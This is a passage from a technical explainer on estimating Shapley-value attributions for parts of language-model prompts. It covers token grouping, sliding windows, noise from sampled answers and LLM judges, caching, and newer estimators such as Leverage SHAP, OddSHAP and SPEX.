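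This result is useful even though the scores of the four tokens are wrong, because neither permutation sampling nor ordinary KernelSHAP can score all 1,024 tokens with so few calls. Separating the token from its neighbours in every context would take 2,048 calls. If many tokens matter, the queue has no single path to follow, and the result is closer to the even split.

A user can also keep the tree without leaving credit on internal nodes. According to the SHAP notebook, the Exact and Permutation explainers can both do this, and all three explainers agree when there is no limit on calls. The Permutation explainer has sampling error instead, and it still needs at least one call per token to complete an order.

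### Evidence from images

The best tests of different trees come from image classifiers, where the players are pixels. SHAP's standard image tree cuts a picture into rectangles, regardless of what it shows. *ShapBPT* builds its tree by merging neighbouring regions of similar colour. Rashid and colleagues compared the two with 100, 500 and 1,000 model calls and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the outlines of objects. The colour-based tree generally did better across seven tasks, with a few exceptions on individual scores.

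One of the tasks isolated the error caused by stopping early. It replaced the neural network with a payoff equal to the fraction of an object's pixels that were visible. This payoff has no interactions, so any tree would give the exact Shapley values with enough calls. The colour-based tree still scored better at every budget, because it reached the edges of the object in fewer splits. In a separate test with 100 calls and a real classifier, removing colour from the merging rule reduced the best overlap between the highlighted area and the object by 24%.

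People also preferred the colour-based tree. In one study, 20 participants each ranked explanations for four images. The colour-based tree came first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangular tree in 6%. This preference isn't evidence of accuracy, since people may just like a sharp outline.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, report more mixed results. Their tree starts from edges in the image and merges neighbouring regions with similar model scores. On ImageNet pictures, O-Shap had the best overlap with object outlines, at 0.34 compared with 0.28 for standard SHAP, but on a bounding-box measure it scored 0.47, below standard SHAP's 0.61. They also prove that their tree keeps the classifier's labels consistent between small and large regions, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores,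 which may not be true of a neural network.

Both papers support the claim that the tree matters at small budgets. The result without interactions should carry over to text, since it depends only on how quickly the splits isolate the players that matter. The method for building a good tree carries over less well, because neighbouring words are less alike than neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour often belong to one object and should get similar credit, so sharing a leftover equally causes little error, but neighbouring words can have very different effects. In the phrase "A or B." from the flight question, Muse Glimmer's estimated credits were 0.44, −0.72 and −1.30. Sharing their sum equally would give each word −0.53, and "A" would have the wrong sign.

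Words whose effects depend on each other can also be far apart. The letter "B" appears both before the second flight and in the instruction, and each price matters partly because it can be compared with the other. A tree whose groups are continuous stretches of text can't put such words in a small group of their own.

### What grouping gains

Grouping tokens is most justified when separating them makes little sense. The model may respond quite differently to half of a name, or to the "not" of "not good", than to the whole phrase. In an Owen value, a group's total credit equals the Shapley value it would have as a single player. SHAP's documentation presents this as an advantage for dependent features, because the total doesn't depend on how the model responds when the group is broken up.

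*Why Groups Matter* illustrates the same advantage with a credit-scoring model that uses payment history and income. One version of the data counts payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late. Another version gives the same information by counting all late payments and those more than three months late. For the example applicant, who has 40 long-overdue payments, either payment history or income alone is enough to raise the predicted risk to almost 1.

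In the first version, only one of the two payment columns matters, so payment history and income each get a Shapley value of 1/2. In the second, each payment column is sufficient by itself, so the three columns are interchangeable players with 1/3 each, and payment history's total rises to 2/3. Treating the two payment columns as one player gives payment history 1/2 in both versions. A tokenizer that splits a name into two recognisable pieces could inflate the name's total credit in the same way.

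Grouping also produces more readable prompts. If half of 1,024 tokens are kept at random, the visible text consists of about 256 separate fragments. On a balanced tree, every prompt that PartitionExplainer evaluates consists of at most ten blocks, most of them much longer than a word. Models can behave erratically on text full of gaps, so having fewer gaps may make the payoffs more meaningful. Some of the problem remains because the last splits still separate single tokens from their neighbours.

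### Sentences and passages as players

A simpler approach makes each sentence or passage a single player and never splits it. ContextCite, for example, removes whole passages. The game then has far fewer players, and its exact Shapley values treat them all symmetrically.

Grouping tokens into sentences can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. The 1,000-token prompt in the earlier example had a total credit of 5 and residuals of 0.5 log-odds. If it has 40 sentences and the residuals stay the same size, the average sentence has a credit of 0.125, and 1,000 KernelSHAP calls give a standard error of about 0.05. Those calls are enough to separate the average sentence from zero by two standard errors, which took 600,000 calls for the average token. However, sentence-level credits don't show which word in a sentence mattered, or whether a sentence with no credit contains two strong effects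 that cancel.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, a framework that combines coarse and fine units. It first scores paragraphs or sentences, then splits a few of them into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix. A grammatical parser finds the phrase boundaries, so the units are less arbitrary than blocks of 64 tokens.

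At ten calls per unit, the first pass over the prompt with 40 sentences takes 400 calls. If the user then divides three sentences into 20 words each, the second pass has 97 units and takes 970 calls. Scoring 1,000 tokens at the same rate would take 10,000 calls. But a sentence whose words have effects that cancel out gets a low score in the first pass and may never be divided, which is the same problem as in PartitionExplainer's queue.

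MExGen also lets users exclude parts of the prompt from the attribution, such as the question or a fixed template. Those parts then stay in every coalition. This makes sense when users only care about the retrieved text, but it changes the reference that the other parts are measured against. In the flight question, excluding the answer instruction would matter a great deal because it received more of Muse Glimmer's credit than any other part.

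The suggested figure of ten calls per unit is for C-LIME, one of the scoring methods in MExGen. C-LIME fits a linear model to prompts with only a few units missing, so its scores describe the effects of small changes to the complete prompt. These scores are closer to leave-one-out effects than to Shapley values, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to Shapley estimates.

If each retrieved document is one unit, the rule would allow 100 calls for ten documents and 1,000 calls for 100 documents. With KernelSHAP and the same total credit and residuals as before, the standard error would be about 0.12 for ten documents, compared with an average credit of 0.5. For 100 documents, the standard error and the average credit would both be about 0.05. A fixed number of calls per document is therefore less reliable when the same credit is spread over more documents. With only ten documents, 1,024 calls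 would give exact values.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionExplainer on summarisation and question answering, allowing PartitionExplainer at least as many model calls. They removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how much the model's support for its original answer fell. C-LIME, a version of MExGen, scored higher than PartitionExplainer in all five combinations of model and dataset. The gap was larger for DistilBart, a small summarisation model (14.7 compared with 10.7 on one dataset), than for the larger Flan-UL2 (21.3 compared with 20.0).

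These results don't show that the tree caused the difference, because the methods also differ in which prompts they evaluate. The test starts from the complete prompt and removes tokens, which favours methods that measure small departures from it. Even a leave-one-out version of MExGen beat PartitionExplainer in three of the five combinations. In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners showed no significant preference between explanations with only sentences and explanations that also included phrases.

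### Sliding windows

Studying a few neighbouring players at a time also limits the number of coalitions. Naudot and colleagues describe a window that moves along the prompt one player at a time. Everything outside the window stays present, and the method calculates exact Shapley values for the players inside it. A player's score is the average of its values over all windows that contain it. A window of one player gives leave-one-out effects, and a window as long as the prompt gives ordinary Shapley values.

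A window of w players has 2^w coalitions, and a prompt of n players has n − w + 1 windows. A 1,000-token prompt with a window of three requires 7,984 payoffs, or about 4,000 model calls if the program reuses repeated payoffs. The number of calls grows in proportion to prompt length, but the scores no longer sum to the prompt's total payoff.

The four-token game shows what goes wrong. With the tokens in the order a, b, c, d and a window of two, the calculation is as follows:

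| Window | Tokens always present | Scores in the window |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | c, d | a = 1/2, b = 1/2 |
| b, c | a, d | b = 1/2, c = 1/2 |
| c, d | a, b | c = 1, d = 0 |

The averages are 1/2 for a, 1/2 for b, 3/4 for c and 0 for d. They add up to 1.75 instead of 1, and c gets more than a and b because it is next to an irrelevant token. Naudot and colleagues use a different game to prove that sliding windows break efficiency and symmetry. The scores printed in their example don't match their algorithm, which gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. The algorithm's scores add up to 3.25 instead of 2 and still confirm both failures. Sliding windows do satisfy the null-player axiom.

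Windows also handle redundancy between distant passages poorly. If two documents contain the same fact and never share a window, one copy is always present when the method removes the other. Both can then score zero, as duplicates do in leave-one-out. L-SHAP, another scoring method in MExGen, has the same weakness because it removes only units close to the one it is scoring.

Naudot and colleagues tested a window of three on medical prompts with four to ten symptoms, using GPT-4.1 mini. The window's agreement with the full Shapley calculation varied less across prompt lengths than leave-one-out's did. They suggest that small windows may be a worthwhile compromise. However, a window of three covers a large part of such short lists but only 0.3% of a 1,000-token prompt, so the test provides little evidence about long prompts.

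### How regrouping changed a result

Mohammadi measured how larger players affect the share of credit given to prices and travel times in the flight questions. He divided the same 16 questions into players in three ways and had Qwen 3.8 27B answer them. The complete prompt and the reference were the same each time, so the total credit was too.

| Players | Number of players | Median share of prices and travel times | Share if all players had equal credit |
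|---|---|---|---|
| Every word or line break | 49 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Spans of several words | 10 | 40.8% | 40% |
| Four values and everything else pooled | 5 | 64.7% | 80% |

The shares are based on absolute credits. Both coarser divisions raised the share in all 16 questions, and the values for these divisions are exact, so sampling error can explain little of the rise. A reader might conclude from the first row alone that the model mostly responds to wording, and from the last row alone the opposite.

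Part of the increase in the second row occurs because the price spans include neighboring tokens. For example, the credit for "costs $200," includes the credit for "costs" and the comma. In the third row, the values are again separate from the surrounding words, but all the other words form a single player, so their positive and negative credits cancel.

Credits with opposite signs partly cancel when they are added, as Muse Glimmer's credits for "A or B." show. As separate players, the three words have a total absolute credit of 2.46 log-odds. Their signed sum is −1.58, so adding the credits before taking the absolute value removes 0.88 from the total. This is more than the 0.79 of absolute credit that the two prices and two travel times have combined. The prices and times would then have a larger share of the total, although their own credits had not changed.

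Pooling also changes how the players divide interactions. Suppose a price and ten other words have a joint effect that appears only when all eleven are present. The price gets 1/11 of that effect if all eleven are separate players, but half if the other ten form one player. Mohammadi notes that pooling can also lower a share, so no general correction converts the shares under one grouping into those under another.

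The last column of the table shows that with 49 players, the four values received more than twice what an equal division would give them. With ten players they received about as much as an equal division would give, and with five they received less. Their share therefore rises largely because there are fewer other players, and the rise is not evidence that the values are more influential than the word-level result suggested.

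One can report credit for larger parts of a prompt without changing the game by estimating each word's credit separately and adding up the results. Mohammadi does this for the question, the labels and the instruction. The sums agree with the word-level values, but the method saves no model calls. It also gives different values from pooling the words first. In the four-token game, the Shapley values of a and b add up to 2/3, but the pair {a, b} receives 1/2 when it is treated as a single player and {c, d} is the other player.

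## What if the model gives different answers to the same prompt?

Mohammadi's payoffs contained little randomness because he read the models' probabilities directly. When users score written answers instead, the same prompt can get a different score each time. Users can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, but a temperature of zero doesn't always remove it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan had GPT-4o summarise the same product reviews ten times at each of four temperatures and compared the summaries by their embeddings. The average similarity was 0.98 at temperature 0, 0.96 at temperature 0.1 and 0.73 at temperature 1.

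### Two sources of variance

With random answers, v(S) can stand for the expected payoff, the average over all the answers the model might give to coalition S. These expected payoffs define a game with exact Shapley values. An estimate of those values now has error from two sources. It covers only some of the coalitions, and each observed payoff differs from its expected value by some noise, with variance ν². If the noise is independent from call to call, the two variances add up. For permutation sampling with T orders and r answers per coalition, the total is about

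$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac{s^2}{T}+\frac{2\nu^2}{rT}$$

The first term is the variance from sampling orders, as before. The second term contains 2ν² because a marginal contribution is the difference between two noisy payoffs.

Noise raises the standard error most for the credits of unimportant words. Suppose the payoffs in Muse Glimmer's flight question had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds. With 20 orders, the standard error for the 200-dollar price would rise from 0.14 to 0.21. For a comma that never affects the answer, it would rise from zero to 0.16, so permutation sampling would lose much of its advantage for such tokens.

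In KernelSHAP, noise adds to the residuals. With M different coalitions and r answers to each, the approximate variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac{2H}{M}\left(1-\frac1n\right)\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\nu^2}{r}\right)$$

Measuring ν² takes few extra calls. One can evaluate 50 of the coalitions a second time and take half the average squared difference between each coalition's two payoffs.

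### New coalitions or repeated answers?

With r calls per coalition, m calls cover m/r different coalitions. Substituting m/r for M makes the KernelSHAP variance proportional to (rσ² + ν²)/m. Increasing r leaves the noise term, ν²/m, unchanged and increases the other term, so it is better to use each call on a new coalition. This is also true for permutation sampling.

The table shows this for KernelSHAP with 50 words, 1,000 calls and a σ of 0.5. It includes the earlier correction for small samples.

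| Answers per coalition | Different coalitions | Standard error without noise | With ν = 0.5 | With ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Even when the noise variance is four times σ², as in the last column, one answer per coalition is best.

Repeats can be worthwhile if they cost less than new coalitions. Some software processes a long prompt once and then samples several answers from it. If processing a prompt costs a and each answer costs b, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at about

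$$r=\frac{\nu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac ab}$$

If the noise and the residuals have equal variance and a prompt costs nine times as much as an answer, it is best to sample three answers per coalition. The variance of the estimate is then 20% lower than with one answer per coalition at the same total cost.

Repeats also make sense in small games, where one can evaluate every coalition and still have calls left. The best prompts to repeat are those with the largest weights in the Shapley formula. With eight players, these are the reference, the complete prompt, the eight prompts with only one player and the eight missing one player. If all 256 payoffs are equally noisy, running each of these 18 prompts four times instead of once takes 54 extra calls, or 21% more, and reduces the noise variance of every credit by about two-thirds.

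### Fresh draws and stored answers

The exact Shapley formula uses most payoffs more than once. In the three-player game, the payoff of a and b together has a weight of 1/6 in a's credit, 1/6 in b's and −1/3 in c's, so it cancels out of the total. Suppose a program calls the model again for each credit and gets payoffs of 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7 instead of 3. The three terms are then 0.55, 0.5 and −0.9, which sum to 0.15 instead of 0, so the credits add up to 4.15 instead of 4.

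Naudot and colleagues prove that credits are not guaranteed to sum to the right total if the model generates a new answer each time a coalition is evaluated. Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it, known as caching, restores the guarantee because it fixes each payoff. *MeClear* (2026), which assigns credit to the stored memories of an AI agent, likewise treats its measured payoffs as a fixed "empirical game" and analyses the error from sampling orders separately.

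Caching also reduces an exact calculation with ten players from 10,240 calls with fresh draws to 1,024. Caching doesn't make any single credit noisier, because each player's formula uses every coalition exactly once either way. It even makes comparisons between players more precise, because an error in the payoff of a coalition that contains both players shifts their credits equally and cancels from the difference. With eight players and equally noisy payoffs, caching reduces the variance of the difference between two credits by about a third.

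However, a cache hides the randomness, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model behaves more consistently than it does. Recalculating from the same cache always gives the same credits, even if unusual answers have distorted them. With eight players and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the cached answers gives each credit a standard error of 0.14. One has to collect a second set of answers to see this variation.

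Noise also weakens the null-player axiom. Naudot and colleagues count it as satisfied with fresh draws, but only in the sense that a player gets zero credit if the observed payoffs never change when it joins. A word that doesn't affect the expected payoffs will rarely meet this condition, so it usually gets some credit by chance.

Averaging several answers per coalition brings the credits closer to those the expected payoffs would give. Naudot and colleagues point out that the credits still don't add up to the correct total if the program draws new answers each time it uses a coalition. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it fixes this.

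Naudot and colleagues tested caching on the same symptom lists they used to test their sliding window. GPT-4.1 mini named the most likely disease at a temperature of 0.2, and the payoff was the embedding similarity between its answer and the answer for the full prompt. They plotted the cosine similarity between each method's credits and those from a full Shapley calculation that used fresh draws. The cached version's similarity stayed the most stable as the number of symptoms changed.

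This result suggests that caching makes little difference at a low temperature, but it doesn't show how accurate either version is, because the comparison standard was a single noisy calculation. Two calculations can also have high cosine similarity and still rank players with nearly equal credits differently.

### Probabilities, sampled answers and similarity

Reading an exact log-probability from an open-weight model avoids the noise of sampling answers, though small numerical differences can remain, as they did for Qwen. The undated blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that, among commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude provide no log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini provide them only for the most likely tokens. Providers can change this access, so it is worth checking the current documentation for the exact model. Even log-probabilities for the most likely tokens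 may not be enough, because the target answer can drop off that list when words are missing from the prompt.

If the model's probabilities aren't available, a user can sample answers and count how often the target appears, but this takes many more calls. For example, estimating Muse Glimmer's probability of 0.438 for "A" with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 sampled answers, whereas reading the probability directly takes one call.

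Attribution still works better with one answer sampled from each of many coalitions, using a payoff of 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". If both answers are about equally likely for every coalition, ν is 0.5. With 50 words and 1,000 KernelSHAP calls, this noise alone gives each credit a standard error of about 0.05. The average credit is at most 0.02, because the 50 credits can't add up to more than 1.

Sampling also changes the game, because the payoff's expected value is a probability instead of log-odds. A single answer can't be used to calculate log-odds, since it gives a probability of 0 or 1, which makes them infinite. The change of scale matters most when one answer is much more likely than the other. In Mohammadi's blank-line test, for example, a thousand sampled answers from Gemma 4 31B would probably have included the cheaper flight at most once, and would not have shown the 5.19 log-odds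 of movement.

Similarity payoffs have an additional source of randomness, because every coalition's payoff depends on the same full-prompt answer, which is itself a random draw. If that answer happens to mention an unusual detail, the words that lead to the detail get more credit. Evaluating more coalitions can't average out this randomness. One can either repeat the attribution with several full-prompt answers or accept that the credits explain one particular answer.

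### Noise from summaries and judges

When a second model grades the answers, its scores can vary too. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's main study, GPT-4o summarised each set of reviews and then scored the summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the product's key characteristics. They evaluated every coalition, so all the randomness in their Shapley values came from the payoffs.

To find out where the variance in scores came from, Ye and Yoganarasimhan took five questions with five reviews each, generated three summaries for every set of reviews and scored each summary three times. The variance of the scores within a set averaged 0.25. They attribute 53% of this variance to differences between summaries and 47% to the judge giving the same summary different scores.

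However, they measured the differences between summaries by comparing averages of only three scores, which still contain some judge noise. After correcting for this, the summaries account for about 44% of the variance and the judge for 56%. The next table uses these corrected shares to predict how much variance remains after averaging four scores in different ways.

| Summaries | Scores per summary | Variance compared with a single score |
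|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 58% |
| 2 | 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |

Scoring the same summary repeatedly can't remove the variance between summaries. But generating a summary takes more compute than scoring one, so scoring each summary several times can still be efficient. By the same reasoning as for repeated answers, four scores per summary would be best if generating a summary took about 13 times as much compute as scoring it.

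Ye and Yoganarasimhan also measured how repeats affect the Shapley values themselves. For one question with four reviews, they calculated the values six times with each combination of one to four summaries and one to four scores. With one summary, the average variance fell from 0.158 with one score to 0.079 with three and 0.062 with four. With two scores per summary, it fell from 0.151 with one summary to 0.032 with two.

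They conclude that the gains level off after about two summaries or three scores. Averaging any noisy measurement has this effect. The second score removes half of the judge noise, the third another sixth and the fourth a twelfth. The exact figures are less reliable. Doubling the summaries should halve the variance, but the measured variance fell by 79%, probably because six repetitions are too few to measure a variance well.

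In a larger test with five questions and ten repetitions, the variance fell from about 0.25 with one score to 0.05 with four. Such a large drop is hard to explain unless the summaries stayed the same, so the test probably measured only judge noise. In their main experiments, Ye and Yoganarasimhan used one summary and four scores, which cost about $1.30 per question, so their credits still depend on which summary GPT-4o wrote for each coalition.

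Replacing the judge changes the expected payoffs and therefore defines a different game. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the same summaries, the resulting Shapley values had a correlation of 0.915 with those from GPT-4o. Collecting more scores from either model would not remove the remaining disagreement.

### Different scores for equivalent answers

Some judge errors don't vary between runs. Patel and colleagues had a model grade two answers to a question about the writer Connie May Fowler. Both answers said she was a memoirist and named the same two memoirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs, so repeating the evaluation would not have revealed the error.

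The first answer came from four relevant sources, and the second from those four plus an irrelevant one. A Shapley calculation would therefore give the irrelevant source a marginal contribution of 0.7 in this coalition. Generating several answers per coalition might average out some of the effect of wording, but only if the judge doesn't consistently favour a style that the extra source tends to produce.

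MaxShapley avoids the problem by never grading whole answers from different coalitions. The search model answers once, with all the sources. A second model then breaks this answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The payoff of a set of sources I is

$$U(I)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in I}v_{ij}$$

where v_{ij} is source i's support for key point j and w_j is the weight of that point. Only the best available source counts for each point.

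This payoff makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. Suppose three sources support one key point with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The first two split the 0.6 that both can provide, and the first also gets the remaining 0.3, which only it can provide. The credits are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the best score, 0.9. With six sources and three key points, the method needs 18 support scores, while an ordinary exact calculation evaluates 64 coalitions.

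Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with GPT-4.1 nano on 295 questions with six sources each. On one of the three datasets, its top sources had a Jaccard overlap of 0.88 with the sources people had marked as relevant. It used 5.4% of the tokens that full Shapley values required. On the other two datasets, it matched the human labels better than full Shapley values did. Patel and colleagues consider this consistent with the judge's sensitivity to wording. Another likely reason is that what people mean by relevance is closer to support for a key point than to a source's effect on the model.

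The remedy replaces the original game with a different one. The search model never answers with a source missing, so the credits show how well the sources support a given answer, not how the answer depends on them. A source can get full credit for a fact that the model would have stated without it. The payoff also can't make two sources worth more together than separately. If a key point follows only from combining two documents, each may get a low support score, and the maximum of those scores can't reflect the support they provide together.

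A second source that confirms a well-supported point does not raise the payoff. Patel and colleagues describe a variant that rewards such confirmation by adding a fraction λ of the point's value for each further source. With λ = 0.5, two sources that fully support a point get 0.75 each instead of 0.5. They warn that this variant can reward copies of the same text as if they were independent evidence.

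The support scores still come from a language model and can contain errors, but an error now affects only the credits for one key point. Patel and colleagues also shuffle the sources before each call, because models can favour text in certain positions. In a test on 30 questions, MaxShapley's overlap with the human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first. Shuffling keeps any source from benefiting consistently, but it turns the position effect into additional noise.

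### Rankings over 30 runs

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, measured how much random answers change a ranking. They had GPT-5.2 score the risks described in company reports from 0 to 10 and divided the score among the sections on different types of risk. They calculated exact Shapley values in 30 separate runs and measured how far each section's rank was, on average, from its rank by mean credit. The results for Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, were:

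| Section | Mean credit | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0 |

The top two sections and the last one kept their places in every run. The middle three have almost equal credits, and their order was essentially random. Shuffling three sections at random would shift them by an average of 1, 0.67 and 1 places, close to the measured values.

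Averaging the runs gave much more precise credits than a single run did. The 95% confidence interval for the credit section's mean credit is 3.92 to 4.15, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs.

The results for the bank are weaker evidence about the effect of missing text than they seem. GPT-5.2 read the full risk disclosure and scored all 64 combinations of sections in a single reply, so the payoffs are the model's estimates of what each combination would be worth, not its responses to shortened prompts. Scores written in one reply may also be more consistent with each other than scores from separate calls.

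For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo used a separate call for each combination and scored the change in risk from 2020 to 2021. The pattern was similar. The two sections with the largest credits, 2.80 and 1.84, shifted in rank by an average of 0 and 0.07, while sections with credits of 0.24 and 0.11 shifted by 0.67 and 0.40. Both examples had only six players and no error from sampling coalitions, so the changes in rank came entirely from variation in the model's scores.

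## Can newer estimators get reliable values from the same number of calls?

KernelSHAP's sampling error comes from the residuals, which are the gaps between a prompt's payoffs and the sums of its players' credits. Newer estimators reduce this error by choosing coalitions more carefully or by fitting a model that can represent interactions. The ones that need the fewest calls rely on strong assumptions, for example that only a few words matter.

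### Leverage SHAP: choosing coalitions

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP draws nearly empty and nearly complete coalitions less often than KernelSHAP does. It picks a coalition size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, about 5% of its coalitions contain or leave out fewer than 24 tokens, compared with about half for KernelSHAP. Leverage SHAP reweights the payoffs in the regression so that the solution still approaches the Shapley values, and it uses paired sampling.

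The earlier variance formula for KernelSHAP gives an estimate of the saving. If the average squared residual depends only on coalition size, both methods have an error variance of about 2Hσ²/m without pairing, where σ² is an average of the squared residuals that each method weights differently. KernelSHAP weights all sizes equally, while Leverage SHAP gives most weight to nearly empty and nearly complete coalitions, where residuals are usually small because the fit matches the empty and complete prompts exactly. For many small pairwise interactions of random sign, Leverage SHAP's variance would be about 57% of KernelSHAP's with 101 players and 40% with 1,000.

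On eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP, which also uses paired sampling. On a dataset about community crime, with ten calls per player, Leverage SHAP's mean squared error was 1.4% of the squared Shapley values, compared with 2.3% for KernelSHAP.

Musco and Witter also prove an accuracy guarantee. With a number of calls of the order of n log n + n/ε, the estimates satisfy, with high probability,

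$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where γ measures how large the residuals are compared with the part of the payoffs that the credits explain. Consider again the 1,000-token prompt with one credit of 1, a spread of 0.01 among the others and a σ of 0.5. There γ is about 3.4. Keeping the squared error below 10% of the squared credits requires an ε of about 0.03, which makes n/ε about 34,000 before any constant factor. The guarantee therefore offers little reassurance at 2,000 calls.

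### PolySHAP, OddSHAP and RegressionMSR: fitting the interactions

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. The term for players a and b counts only when both are present, and its coefficient is later split equally between them. With a term for each pair of players, the regression fits the original three-player game perfectly and recovers its exact Shapley values.

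The estimates converge to the Shapley values whichever interactions the user includes, but a bad choice wastes calls. The regression also needs more calls than it has terms. Fitting all pairs gives the same estimates as paired KernelSHAP, so triples are the first addition that can help. For 50 words, adding triples to the single words and pairs raises the number of terms from 1,275 to 20,875. For 1,000 tokens, the total would be more than 166 million.

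OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps only a few of these interactions. It writes the payoff as a weighted sum of parity terms, one for each group of players. The term for a group T equals 1 when an even number of its members are present and −1 when an odd number are. If F(T) is its weight, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

In the original three-player game, the weights for a, b and c alone are −1, −0.75 and −0.25, and the weight for all three together is zero. The formula gives the exact values of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Groups with an even number of players don't appear in it, so OddSHAP can ignore them. It then works as follows:

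1. Evaluate random coalitions together with their complements.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the payoffs. These are sequences of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.
3. Extract the largest parity terms with an odd number of players from the trees.
4. Fit a regression with these terms and the single players, and calculate its Shapley values.

By default, OddSHAP allows one term in its regression for every ten calls. With 50 words and 5,000 calls, the regression can include 450 interactions as well as the 50 words. With fewer than ten calls per player, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this happens with fewer than 10,000 calls.

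RegressionMSR also fits trees, but then corrects their errors. If g(S) is the trees' prediction for coalition S, the linearity axiom gives

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$$

The method calculates the Shapley values for g from the trees, without further model calls, and adds sampling estimates of the values for the remainder, v − g. The better the trees predict, the smaller the remainder and its sampling error. Even if they predict badly, the estimate still converges to the Shapley values.

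### Accuracy at 100 calls per player

Fumagalli and colleagues tested these estimators on eight games with known Shapley values, using 30 predictions from each. The table shows the estimators' mean squared error on the only text game and the largest game, at about 100 calls per player. In the text game, DistilBERT classified the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews. In the largest game, a model made predictions from 101 columns of crime data.

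| Estimator | 14-token text, 1,440 calls | 101 columns, 11,126 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 |
| Trees without correction | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |

On the crime data, permutation sampling had 21 times the mean squared error of OddSHAP. Since permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of calls, it would need roughly 230,000 calls to match the error OddSHAP reached with 11,126. On the text, OddSHAP's error was only 40% below Leverage SHAP's, and RegressionMSR did better than both. RegressionMSR's correction reduced the trees' error about tenfold in both games.

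The crime result is weak evidence about how estimators perform on prompts. Six of the eight games, including that one, explain boosted-tree models, which probably favours estimators that fit trees. Another method in the benchmark ignores all interactions of five or more players. It had the lowest error on a cancer dataset, but its error on the text was 1.6 × 10⁻³, more than twice that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that such large interactions are mostly negligible in tree models but not in neural networks.

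The text game is also very small. Its 1,440 calls cover 9% of all coalitions, which would be infeasible for a long prompt. Even at 100 calls per player, a 2,000-token prompt would take 200,000 calls.

The advantages shrink at lower budgets. Below ten calls per player, OddSHAP's trees gave results comparable to RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues report in *PolySHAP* that the tree-based method ProxySPEX was more accurate than KernelSHAP below five calls per player and about as accurate above that.

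### SPEX and ProxySPEX: few interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few parity terms have weights far from zero, and that each involves a small number of players. It chooses coalitions with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important group of players leaves its own pattern in the payoffs, and the algorithm decodes the group's members from that pattern without checking every possible group.

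ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the important interactions are nested. If three words matter together, smaller groups of those words should also matter. Gradient-boosted trees are good at finding such groups because each branch adds one word at a time. ProxySPEX therefore fits trees to random coalitions and keeps their largest parity terms. About 200 terms were usually enough.

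Butler and colleagues tested the assumption by removing one member at a time from the largest interactions and checking whether the smaller group was also among the largest. It was in more than 80% of cases. But the test used 20 examples from a film-review classifier and a model that matches images with captions, so it doesn't show that interactions are nested when a language model writes an answer. The trees also performed poorly on an artificial game with ten five-player interactions and no important smaller groups.

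Kang and colleagues measured how well SPEX predicted the payoffs of 10,000 new random coalitions. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average payoff, and negative for predictions worse than that. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP contains questions that require operations such as counting or addition.

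| Task | Players | Model calls | R², SPEX | R², best linear fit | R², KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX scales to prompts of more than 1,000 words, but it uses at least 20 calls per word. For the longest reviews, its fitted model had only about 82 terms on average, far too few to rank every word.

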